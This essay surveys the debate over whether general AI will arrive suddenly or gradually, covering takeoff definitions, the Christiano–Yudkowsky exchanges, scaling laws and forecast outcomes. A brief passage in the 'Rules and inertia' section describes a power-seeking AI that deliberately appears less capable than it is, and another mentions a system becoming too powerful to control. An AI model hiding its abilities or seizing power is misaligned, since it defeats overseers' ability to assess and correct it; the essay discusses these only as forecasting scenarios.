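# Could general AI appear suddenly, or only as a gradual extension of current machine learning?

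## What would it mean for general AI to appear suddenly?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some researchers expect it to appear suddenly, when someone discovers an idea that earlier systems lacked and uses it to build a far more capable one. Others expect it to be one more step in machine learning research, after weaker systems have already changed much of the world. How it arrives would affect how much warning people get and whether a single company or government could pull far ahead of the rest.

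Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper for machines that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

Machine learning is the technique behind almost all current AI. Programmers give a model a great many examples, and an algorithm finds the patterns, so the programmers do not write out the rules themselves. In deep learning, the main form, data passes through layers of simple processing units that loosely resemble brain cells. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the layers can detect useful features that nobody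 programmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model, in which the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces.

A model's performance depends on its data, its training compute (the total calculation used to train it) and its algorithms, which determine how much performance each unit of calculation yields. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give rough growth rates for compute and algorithms. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, the industry spends about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms cut the calculation needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplied together, these rates mean that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra calculation, grows about 11-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues round this down to ten.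 Most of the algorithmic gain came from many small improvements rather than rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind most leading models.

Size explains less of the recent progress in AI than it used to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from extra computing while a model answers. This work produced reasoning models, which are trained to work through long chains of steps before they answer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The meaning of "an extension of current machine learning" therefore shifts over time, because the methods keep changing within the same line of research.

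"General" is no better defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the think tank RAND, lists eight definitions in use. OpenAI's charter defines it by performance at most economically valuable work. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and another counts only AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The choice matters because forecasts can differ widely even for milestones that sound nearly the same. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

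Some definitions favor one answer from the start. One of the eight scores a system across ten areas of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory, and gives GPT-4 27% and the later GPT-5 57%. On a scale like this, systems approach general AI by degrees. Under a definition with a single threshold, a system crosses it on a particular day, and general AI's arrival will look sudden even if the progress leading to it was smooth.

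### Four meanings of "sudden"

People who argue about whether general AI could appear suddenly often mean different things by "suddenly". A 2020 forum post, *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”*, distinguishes between a jump above the earlier trend, a high rate of progress, and a short time on the calendar. Surprise to outsiders should be treated as a fourth meaning.

A jump is a departure from the earlier trend in AI progress. If AI had improved slowly for years and one new system then reached a level of ability decades earlier than expected from that trend, that would be a jump, even if the project behind it had taken ten years.

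AI progress could be very fast without departing from its earlier trend. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2023) compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours, but which would still be a terrible place to ski. The post describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. That forecast involves no break in trend, yet the whole change could happen in the time it takes to complete a university degree.

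In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In Matthew Barnett's summary of the scheme (*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, 2020), a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The scheme doesn't cover the years before human-level AI, which most of the dispute is about.

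General AI could seem to appear suddenly to the public even if its developers saw it improve gradually. Sarma and colleagues note that the first system with a given ability will probably exist inside the company that built it, and that the company may keep it there for some time for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. A laboratory could improve its models week by week, at a pace its own staff find unremarkable, and then release the result to a public that last saw the state of the art a year earlier.

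*More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* raises the possibility that if AI progress is smooth and slow enough, people may get used to each step and miss where the steps are leading, whereas a jump would at least alarm them, though perhaps too late to be of use.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts offers a workable way to measure jumps in progress. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past trends would predict. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years that the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

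Suppose a metric stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later a new development takes it to 800. This is the worked example in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, and the sum is short:

(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years

At the old rate, 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is more than ten years and large if it is more than a hundred, so this one is substantial but just short of large.

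Because the years that actually passed are subtracted, the discontinuity can be zero even when anyone alive at the time would call the progress sudden. This happens if a field stalls for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress at once, because it has only returned to its trend.

The answer also depends on how the researcher models past progress. If the same history is treated as exponential growth of a third of a percent a year, rather than linear growth of 2 units a year, the jump shrinks from 95 years to about 81. AI Impacts chooses between such models by judgment and leans toward exponential curves in doubtful cases. Its researchers conclude that a period of faster growth has begun only after two jumps in a row. They label a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend, since a new point can easily miss a line drawn through sparse or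 noisy data.

The faster a trend already is, the larger a jump must be to equal ten years of progress. If effective compute for AI grows tenfold a year, a discovery that made training a hundred times more efficient overnight would amount to only two years of progress. A ten-year discontinuity would take a ten-billionfold gain. AI could therefore go through changes that feel extremely abrupt to everyone involved but fall short of the ten-year mark.

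AI Impacts excludes two kinds of event from the definition. The first is the appearance of something new. The number of general AI systems will go from zero to one at some point, which is infinitely many years of progress on that metric, but this is uninformative because the same is true of the first scooter of a given brand. It is more useful to compare general AI with past progress on a broader measure. The second is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and therefore its own improvement. Such growth could become so steep that people experience it as a jump, but it strictly counts as steep progress because each step would be only a little faster than the one before.

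### "Slow" takeoff, by Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines the speed of AI takeoff by economic growth rather than by changes in AI systems themselves. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling happens without a four-year doubling first. Christiano expects slow takeoff, mainly because cruder AI should come first and already be worth a great deal.

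An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, which doubles it in about 23 years. During the boom after the Second World War it grew by around 5% a year, which doubles it in about 14. Growth in a "slow" takeoff would therefore be several times faster than the best sustained growth on record, and the economy would later double in a single year.

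The test for a sudden takeoff is whether world output doubles over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. By that standard, nearly all of economic history has been slow. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports a search for past exceptions, which found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, for which records are thin. The Industrial Revolution was not among them, so it counts as a slow takeoff even though it transformed the world.

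How abrupt a "slow" takeoff could feel becomes clear from a calculation in an online discussion, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Assume that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the years before and after AI draws level look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
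|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output falls just short of doubling between year 0 and year 4, and any ordinary growth in human output closes the gap. Output then doubles in a single year, so Christiano's condition is barely met. Yet by the end of year 1 the economy has grown by only 2%, which would not seem unusual, and AI reaches parity with all human labor three years later. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, tripling every year.

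Christiano's two categories leave out anyone who believes that world output will never double within a year, with or without general AI. Barnett calls this position "no takeoff", and it is different from the claim that general AI is impossible.

### Early is not the same as abrupt

These definitions don't specify when general AI would arrive. The five years in the table could begin next January or in 2090, and the curve would be just as smooth. AI could also stagnate for half a century and then advance abruptly. "Slow takeoff" describes the pace of progress, so it doesn't imply that there are decades to prepare.

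The forum writer Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, thinks the word "slow" is harmful for this reason and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Raemon also suspects, without much confidence, that smooth takeoffs tend to arrive sooner. If progress is smooth, useful AI is already speeding up the development of better AI years before general AI exists. A sharp takeoff suggests that nobody applied AI seriously to AI research until near the end. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a gradual takeoff is more likely if general AI comes early than if it comes late. Both arguments are about likelihood, and many things could prove them wrong, but they are enough to show that a forecast of general AI within a few years is not evidence for a jump.

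### The curve depends on what it measures

Even people who agree on a definition can reach opposite conclusions about whether a change was sudden if they measure different things. AI Impacts gives the example of the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton. A new gin might change the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, the number of injuries or the number of gins in use. These need not all jump at the same time.

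The sudden appearance of general AI could mean a jump in mainly one of three things: its ability, its economic value or its power. Ability could jump inside a laboratory while the economy barely changes, because firms take time to reorganise around a new technology. A researcher who forecasts general AI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues point out that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after it first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will necessarily take as long, because software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

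Output is also a crude measure. If AI made half of all goods almost free and the other half only slightly cheaper, measured output would depend mostly on the half that had hardly changed. It would be nearly the same whether prices in the first half had fallen tenfold or ten-thousandfold.

A modest lead could matter most when suddenness is measured by power. In the scenario that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made famous, as Barnett summarises it, a single system quickly becomes too powerful for the rest of the world to control. World output might show nothing unusual beforehand. Robin Hanson, an economist and Yudkowsky's long-standing opponent on this point, expects no project to get so far ahead of the others, yet argues that AI could make the economy double within months. His view is therefore gradual in terms of who holds power but startling in terms of economic growth.

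Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the stretch of history a forecaster extrapolates from. Barnett observes that technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so anyone who projected the 1700s forward would have missed the Industrial Revolution and called it a break. Over ten thousand years, the same event fits a pattern in which each era of growth outpaces the last. In hindsight, one can nearly always find a curve that makes an event look smooth, so a claim that general AI will arrive gradually or abruptly is only worth testing if its author names the metric and the baseline beforehand.

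## Why expect general AI to grow gradually out of current research?

The best-known argument for a gradual arrival rests on the fact that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) applies this to AI. If many teams are trying to build an extremely capable AI, one of them will first build a somewhat weaker AI, because it is easier to build and almost as useful. That weaker AI will be powerful enough to transform the economy and the military balance, so the extremely capable AI will arrive in a world that AI has already changed a great deal.

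The same reasoning applies to the weaker AI, which must have had a weaker predecessor of its own, and so on back to systems that people already use. It also applies to self-improvement. If one AI could make itself vastly superhuman in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and would have become vastly superhuman first.

Christiano also argued that if someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it. The earlier investors would have made enormous profits during those six months.

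Yudkowsky rejects nearly all of this. In September 2021, after Yudkowsky had written a lengthy running commentary on the essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about it in an online chat. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra joined them a week later, and the three looked for predictions on which the two sides differed. Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) returned to the subject in November. The transcripts are long, and the two men are sometimes bad-tempered and often misunderstand each other, but the exchanges show which premises each man's argument depends on.

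One of Christiano's premises is that people rarely leave an obvious profit unclaimed for long. In his November exchange with Yudkowsky, he split this into two tendencies. The first is that many people usually work in a field that is worth a lot of money. The second is that giant leaps are rare in a field where many people have been making steady progress, because somebody has already found the easy gains. He accepts that leaps happen in small fields, such as computer Go before DeepMind's program AlphaGo, but fewer such fields should remain as AI becomes more valuable.

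He describes these as tendencies and is still quite uncertain. In the discussion below that transcript, he put the chance of a fast takeoff, as he defines it, at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expects at 10% to 20%.

### If known methods are enough

The argument so far would apply to almost any technology, but there is also a reason specific to AI to expect continuity. Christiano uses the term "prosaic AGI" for general AI built by scaling up known methods, with no new insight into the nature of intelligence. If that is possible, what remains is to add compute and data and refine the methods, all of which can be done gradually. A company that buys more chips gets a somewhat better model. This path doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, though one could happen if somebody suddenly spent far more than anyone has before.

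Scaling laws are the main evidence that progress along this path is regular. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates the resources used in training to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. In its simplest form:

loss = floor + a × (compute)^(−b)

The floor is the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants *a* and *b* come from the data. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above the floor. If that fraction were 10%, the removable loss would fall from 1.00 to 0.90 after the first tenfold increase, then to 0.81 and 0.73 after the next two. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so each step would take roughly a year.

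Researchers can fit such a curve to small models and estimate a large model's loss before they train it. They can also use the curve to measure how much a new idea helps. If an improved design lowers the loss as much as tripling the compute would have, it is equivalent to about six months of progress at the tenfold rate. In the exchange between Christiano and colleagues, Christiano guessed that even the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, was equivalent to only about three times the compute once engineers had tuned both. Yudkowsky doubted the figure. If it is roughly right, the transformer was a modest step by this measure, despite being so celebrated.

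GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, astonished many people, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Matthew Barnett's observation that the GPT models mostly continued the existing trend on one standard test of text prediction. The writer Gwern replied that the continuation was itself surprising. Gwern describes progress as a stack of S-curves: each method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and the overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next method in time. A straight line on a graph can therefore depend on a series of discoveries, any of which might not have happened.

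That is a fair warning against treating a scaling law as a law of nature. It weakens the case for gradual progress less, because progress would stall rather than jump if a needed discovery were missing. A more serious limitation is that the formula predicts loss, while people care about what a model can do. It also doesn't show whether the known methods lead all the way to general AI.

In the September discussions, Yudkowsky described GPT-3's ability as broad but shallow, and expected that no number of added layers would deepen it without a large change in architecture. Christiano didn't think current models lacked an essential component. He expected them to reach human level gradually, with more layers and perhaps a different training objective.

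This seemed testable, so Christiano listed possible innovations and Yudkowsky sorted them into large and small. The sorting didn't help much, because by Yudkowsky's standard researchers were already making large changes more than once a year, and most of these improved results only a little. Christiano then suggested it would be better to ask whether a change keeps models on the old trend or takes them far above it.

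Christiano's view has held up so far on architecture, since most leading models are still transformers. The evidence from training methods is less clear. Much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, which was not used to train GPT-3. Christiano had allowed for a new training objective, so he could call this more of the same, while Yudkowsky could call it one of the missing ingredients. Neither had said beforehand how he would classify it.

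### Many small pieces

An older argument for gradual progress draws on the history of technology and doesn't depend on any particular AI method. Robin Hanson debated the future of AI with Yudkowsky in 2008 and, according to Astral Codex Ten, expected it to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. In the Industrial Revolution, each invention helped people build the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. The world changed over several decades, with no identifiable day on which it became industrialized.

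The comparison depended on Hanson's view that a capable mind is mostly a large stock of particular skills and knowledge, and that general principles contribute comparatively little. If so, no single insight could supply most of a mind's ability, and a team that had one would still have to acquire the rest while its rivals did the same. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected that once researchers had a human-like AI, extra compute and the AI's own contributions would make it far more capable than people within a few hours to a few years.

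By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had refuted Hanson. He told Christiano that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than Yudkowsky himself had predicted, and that years of arguing with Hanson had made his forecasts too conservative. Yudkowsky has a strong point about generality. Hanson's theory suggests that developers would have to build or buy skills one by one, but a single training method now produces models that can translate, write programs and do mathematics. Hanson also expected the first human-level AI to consist of uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading.

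Part of the theory has held up better. A language model acquires its skills from an enormous number of particulars in its training text, even if a single algorithm absorbs them. According to Genewein and colleagues, many small improvements produced most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Hanson therefore seems to have been closer to the truth about how researchers would improve machines, though wrong about how the machines would acquire their abilities.

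Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate but not this theory. He disagrees with many of Hanson's detailed claims about minds and considers them a distraction. His argument works even if intelligence has a simple core, as long as a crude version of that core comes first and is useful.

### Precursors that hardly matter

Yudkowsky grants that any powerful AI will have had precursors, but in his September exchange with Christiano he denies that they must have had much effect. He argues that a system with nineteen of the twenty necessary ideas may have far less than 95% of the final system's impact. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but these were not slightly slower aeroplanes. He also says that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions.

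Cars remained in this condition for years. They were expensive and unreliable, and horses still did most of the work. Anyone who measured the importance of cars by their share of traffic would have seen little change at first, and then cars rapidly replacing horses.

Christiano counts early cars as evidence for gradual progress. In the discussion below the transcript of his conversation with Yudkowsky, he says that a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it replaces. In a small field, people may ignore it until it has overtaken the old one. In an important field, they invest heavily well before that point, so the old and new technologies follow smooth curves that cross, with plenty of data before the crossing. Both men can be right about the car, because the engineering was gradual and the effect on horses came late. For general AI, the question is whether weaker versions would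 affect the world for years or only for weeks.

Yudkowsky answers that companies might pour money into profitable specialized AI while general AI remains an unimpressive sideline until very late. As an analogy, he imagines an investor long ago who wanted to breed the fastest animal on Earth. The investor would have improved the cheetah's muscles and tendons, and would have had little reason to study early humans, who ran slowly and weren't yet intelligent enough to make up for it. Humans did eventually travel faster than cheetahs, but only after they had become intelligent enough to build machines, and by then they dominated the planet.

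Christiano replied that the analogy leaves out the most important job, helping people design robots or better AI. A general AI may be able to do this long before it is the best robot. He expects a mediocre version to be "spectacularly valuable" for research, and so to attract huge investment, years before any version is good enough to take over. Yudkowsky thinks that once AI can replace people at such design work, the end is already very near.

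This disagreement is narrower than the one they started with. Christiano's position is stronger in at least one respect, because AI can help with research without doing all of it. An AI assistant that could not do a programmer's whole job can still help the programmer finish a task sooner. For Yudkowsky to be right, better AI would have to add almost nothing to research for a long time, and then nearly everything within a short time.

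### Rules and inertia

Even useful AI might change the economy very little. Yudkowsky pointed out in September that scientists could already design a vaccine in about a day, and that the years of delay came from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. Flawless translation would not open borders to foreign workers. He told Christiano and colleagues that a car that drives itself correctly in 99% of situations has almost no economic value. Such cars could bring large gains in a new city where they had the roads to themselves, but he thinks the rules no longer let anyone build such a city. He therefore expects world output to stay close to its trend until an AI becomes powerful enough to ignore the rules.

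The growth figures might also hide progress if an AI conceals its abilities. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI whose goal is to seize power but which is not yet strong enough. Its best strategy may be to appear less capable than it is, so growth would look disappointing until the AI no longer had a reason to hold back.

Christiano and Cotra replied that Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries, since anyone would expect housing and medicine to change late. They expected rapid growth to begin with semiconductors, data centers, robots, solar panels and the factories that make them, where businesses need fewer official approvals and sell mostly to other businesses. Christiano guessed that by the time AI took over its own improvement, the industries that develop and produce its hardware and software would make up 10% to 20% of the economy. Yudkowsky conceded that a fourfold rise in chip production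 would matter to him even if total economic output grew by only about a tenth.

Rules may cause a sudden change as well as conceal a gradual one. Christiano said that he would consider a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then one day became willing. Useful systems would have kept improving in the meantime, so their accumulated effect would come all at once. His prediction of smooth progress thus depends on people using each generation of AI as it appears.

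The 2021 discussion also produced a rough test. Christiano said that a large gap between what AI looked able to do and what it did in the economy would count in Yudkowsky's favor. As of late 2026, the growth figures show such a gap, since AI can do much skilled work but world output still rises by only a few percent a year. The gap is less obvious in the technology industry, which has bought and used AI about as eagerly as Christiano expected.

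### A method that nobody was watching

Competition smooths progress only if the competitors are working on the right method. Yudkowsky's deepest objection to the economic premise is that important inventions have often come from the edge of a large field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, people were spending plenty of money on transport but very little on powered flight. Similarly, the world could invest a trillion dollars in AI while one group spent a billion on the method that leads to general AI, before anyone else had spent a tenth as much on it.

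Christiano agreed that his view required the opposite assumption. In his November exchange with Yudkowsky, he said that any method close to transforming the world would already have more people working on it than language models had in 2021. He considered even language models a fairly uncrowded field then, 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than semiconductors. He thought a crucial method might still improve faster than its rivals, but he expected speculative investors to have found it by then.

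That same conversation began with a test case, a new system called EfficientZero that had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky initially presented the result, if real, as a refutation of Christiano, because DeepMind had worked hard in the area and he estimated the efficiency gain at between tenfold and a hundredfold. He warned that the two frame counts were not directly comparable, since MuZero seemed to have reached a higher level of play.

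EfficientZero's real gain was probably smaller. Gwern estimated that a version of MuZero designed to reuse old frames would have needed only about four times as many frames to match it. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, which would make another fourfold gain unremarkable. DeepMind also turned out to have a similar result, and it had not been focusing on this measure before. Yudkowsky conceded the point, but added that progress would look smooth in most weeks even if sharp jumps sometimes occurred, so one unremarkable result could shift the odds only slightly.

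A reader of the exchange raised a harder problem, which is that Christiano's prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Almost nobody was working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers arrived, but a fair number of people were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. After any breakthrough, a defender of gradual progress can say that the winning method belonged to a small field of its own. Christiano replied that his claim is about frequency. In his view, methods from nowhere do sometimes overtake the state of the art in something people care about, but they account for a small share of technological progress, and the projects they can unexpectedly overtake become smaller relative to the whole field as it grows.

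By this measure, the situation in 2026 favors Christiano more than it did in 2021. The leading candidates for general AI descend from language models, which are now the most crowded part of the field. If general AI comes from them, his assumption will have held comfortably. But heavy investment in language models won't prevent a surprise if general AI comes from somewhere else.

### How the forecasts turned out

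Christiano and Yudkowsky each believed that the existing record supported him, so they tried to agree on forecasts that would test their views against each other. They found only a few, and most were Christiano's. He expected the value of AI and investment in it to rise steadily, whereas Yudkowsky said he knew little about what would happen in the years before general AI.

Spending is one of the clearer markers for testing the gradual view. In a discussion with Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky said that single AGI projects costing more than $50 billion would be slight evidence for Christiano's gradual view, and that projects costing $10 trillion would be strong evidence. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. That is ten times the lower threshold, but data centers also serve paying customers, and the partners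 may not spend everything they announced.

Christiano said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI computing has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a tenfold rise takes about two and a half years. This growth is extremely fast, but slower than the jump Christiano described.

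Christiano's forecast for coding assistants was too low. In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, he suggested that Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing programs, might quickly reach revenue of somewhat less than $10 million a year and then double annually. After four doublings, that would be at most about $160 million a year. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion six months after its general release. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a jump in income anywhere, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as this one. But programmers had been paying for weaker assistants since 2022, so Claude Code did have useful predecessors, as Christiano's theory requires.

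Christiano also made poor predictions about Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips. He thought that it was selling its chips at about ten times their cost, that competitors would erode this margin, and that its shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company in the world with a market value of $5 trillion. This is a problem for the economic premise. Few profits have ever been more obvious, yet rivals took years to reduce them much, so a determined leader can evidently stay ahead for some time in a well-funded field.

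They finally agreed on a bet in early 2022, which Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. They staked one "bit" of credibility, meaning that if an event happens that one forecaster thought twice as likely as the other did, the odds that he is the better forecaster should double.

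In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. The result favors Yudkowsky, though he too had thought it unlikely.

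The Olympiad result is stronger evidence that AI is progressing quickly than that it progresses in jumps. Wei's announcement, which *openai claims imo gold medal* reproduces at greater length, ranks the Olympiad as the hardest in a series of mathematical tests. Top human solvers need about 0.1 minutes for a problem on the first test, one minute on the second, ten on the third and a hundred at the Olympiad. AI passed through all the intermediate stages, as a gradualist would expect, but faster than either man had thought probable.

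Forecasters on Metaculus moved slightly toward Yudkowsky's view during the debate. Their estimated chance that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year fell by about 4%, to 69%, according to Astral Codex Ten, which still favored Christiano's view.

Christiano's central prediction remains open. He and Yudkowsky agreed in 2021 that if AI clearly caused world output to grow by 10% in a year, this would look like the beginning of the future Christiano describes. Growth has not come close to that figure. Yudkowsky could offer no equivalent sign for his own view, because he expects the economy to look normal until very near the end.

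## Why expect a jump from a missing idea?

Christiano's case for gradual progress assumes that general AI will come from a method that many people are already improving. Other researchers think current methods lack something essential. If someone discovers it late, when computers are already fast and models contain a great deal of knowledge, that one discovery could add years' worth of ability at once. But a missing idea isn't enough reason to expect a jump, because a new idea may help only a little at first.

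### Humans and chimpanzees

Human evolution seems to offer a precedent. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, after more than three billion years of life on Earth. Human and chimpanzee brains still share the same basic design, although the human brain is about three times as large. Yet of the two species, only humans have farmed, built cities and travelled to the Moon. A fairly small change to the brain apparently made an enormous difference to what humans could achieve, and a fairly small change to an AI system might do the same.

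AI Impacts considers a version of this argument based on brain size alone. If a brain three times as large has such dramatic results, then running AI on more hardware should bring disproportionate gains. But in that case developers would have no reason to leave such an easy improvement until last, so they would already be using enormous amounts of hardware by the time they approached general AI. Developers have in fact been increasing training compute for years, so there is little room left for a sudden discovery that size matters.

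Christiano answers in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave more descendants, not skills that will only become useful many generations later. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at passing on discoveries might have had no more offspring than its neighbours, because most of the benefit would have gone to the group. On this view, evolution had not been gradually turning chimpanzees into scientists. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness. They test each model on programming, science and office work, and keep the changes that help, so they should find crude versions of these abilities early and improve them step by step.

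A reader who defended this reply offered the analogy of a student who spends years on physics and then needs abstract algebra to study general relativity. With that preparation, the student learns the algebra very quickly. Anyone who had tracked only the student's algebra would report a sudden leap, though the student's knowledge of physics had grown steadily.

AI Impacts agrees with Christiano and also questions whether individual intelligence explains human success at all. Language lets people share inventions, so a group can accumulate far more knowledge than any member could discover alone. Comparing one human brain with one chimpanzee brain may therefore overstate how much the difference in brains contributed to human success.

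Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing. He considered why chimpanzees have so little culture, meaning skills that individuals learn from one another and build on, despite their good memories and social skills. He gave a 45% chance to an explanation consistent with Christiano's reply, that culture would have been useful but was hard for selection to produce because it needs several participants. For example, a speaker gains nothing without a listener, and the listener has to trust the speaker. He gave 40% to the possibility that culture is nearly useless until a species' other abilities are good enough, and then quickly becomes valuable. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are complex and can only develop on top of many others. If either of the last two explanations is right, progress could have been abrupt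 even under selection for culture.

A little arithmetic shows how culture could suddenly become valuable. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The average number of attempts before someone gets it wrong is then:

1 ÷ (1 − p)

At 90% accuracy, this is 10 attempts. At 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100. Small improvements in copying therefore let a skill survive for many more generations, which leaves more time for someone to improve it. But this calculation assumes that all skills are equally hard to copy. A species might be able to pass on fishing long before it could pass on house-building, in which case the number of skills it preserved would rise gradually.

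Ngo also doubted that AI developers would avoid oversights like evolution's. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of early networks. Developers today choose the training method and the tests, but an algorithm sets the weights, and nobody fully understands the result. Developers may overlook an important ability or fail to find a way to reward it.

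The effect of correcting such an oversight depends on how insight and compute combine. If compute can substitute for insight, its steady growth will make up for missing ideas and smooth out progress. If each makes the other more valuable, an idea that would have brought a modest gain on the computers of 2010 could bring a very large one today. Ngo thought AI had probably been moving towards the second case, because researchers now build less knowledge of particular subjects into their systems. Even so, his analysis made him think a very fast takeoff was only slightly more likely.

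Evolution thus shows that modest changes can have immense effects when nothing is selecting for those effects. AI companies test for almost everything that customers will pay for, so they are most likely to make a similar oversight with an ability that is hard to test, such as learning a job over several months.

### One algorithm

A stronger claim is that intelligence rests mostly on one simple method. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument. People can discover a simple method in very few steps, perhaps one, and if it is also extremely valuable, that step will bring a great deal of progress. One reason to believe that intelligence is simple is that evolution produced it quickly. Another is that the mental moves needed to play Go might be enough for a large class of other intellectual work, given a way to apply them in different contexts.

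The argument implies a jump only if nobody has found the algorithm yet. Deep learning may already be that algorithm, in which case the remaining work is mostly hardware and adjustment.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, doesn't believe that language models will ever become general AI, even with more reinforcement learning and better tools. He argues that general AI depends on at least one very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes regards it as a nearly uniform learning system that starts with random settings. The instructions for building the whole brain must fit into the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. Yet people with this one design have invented farming, science and rockets, none of which existed when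 it evolved. Nobody can yet explain how the cortex does this.

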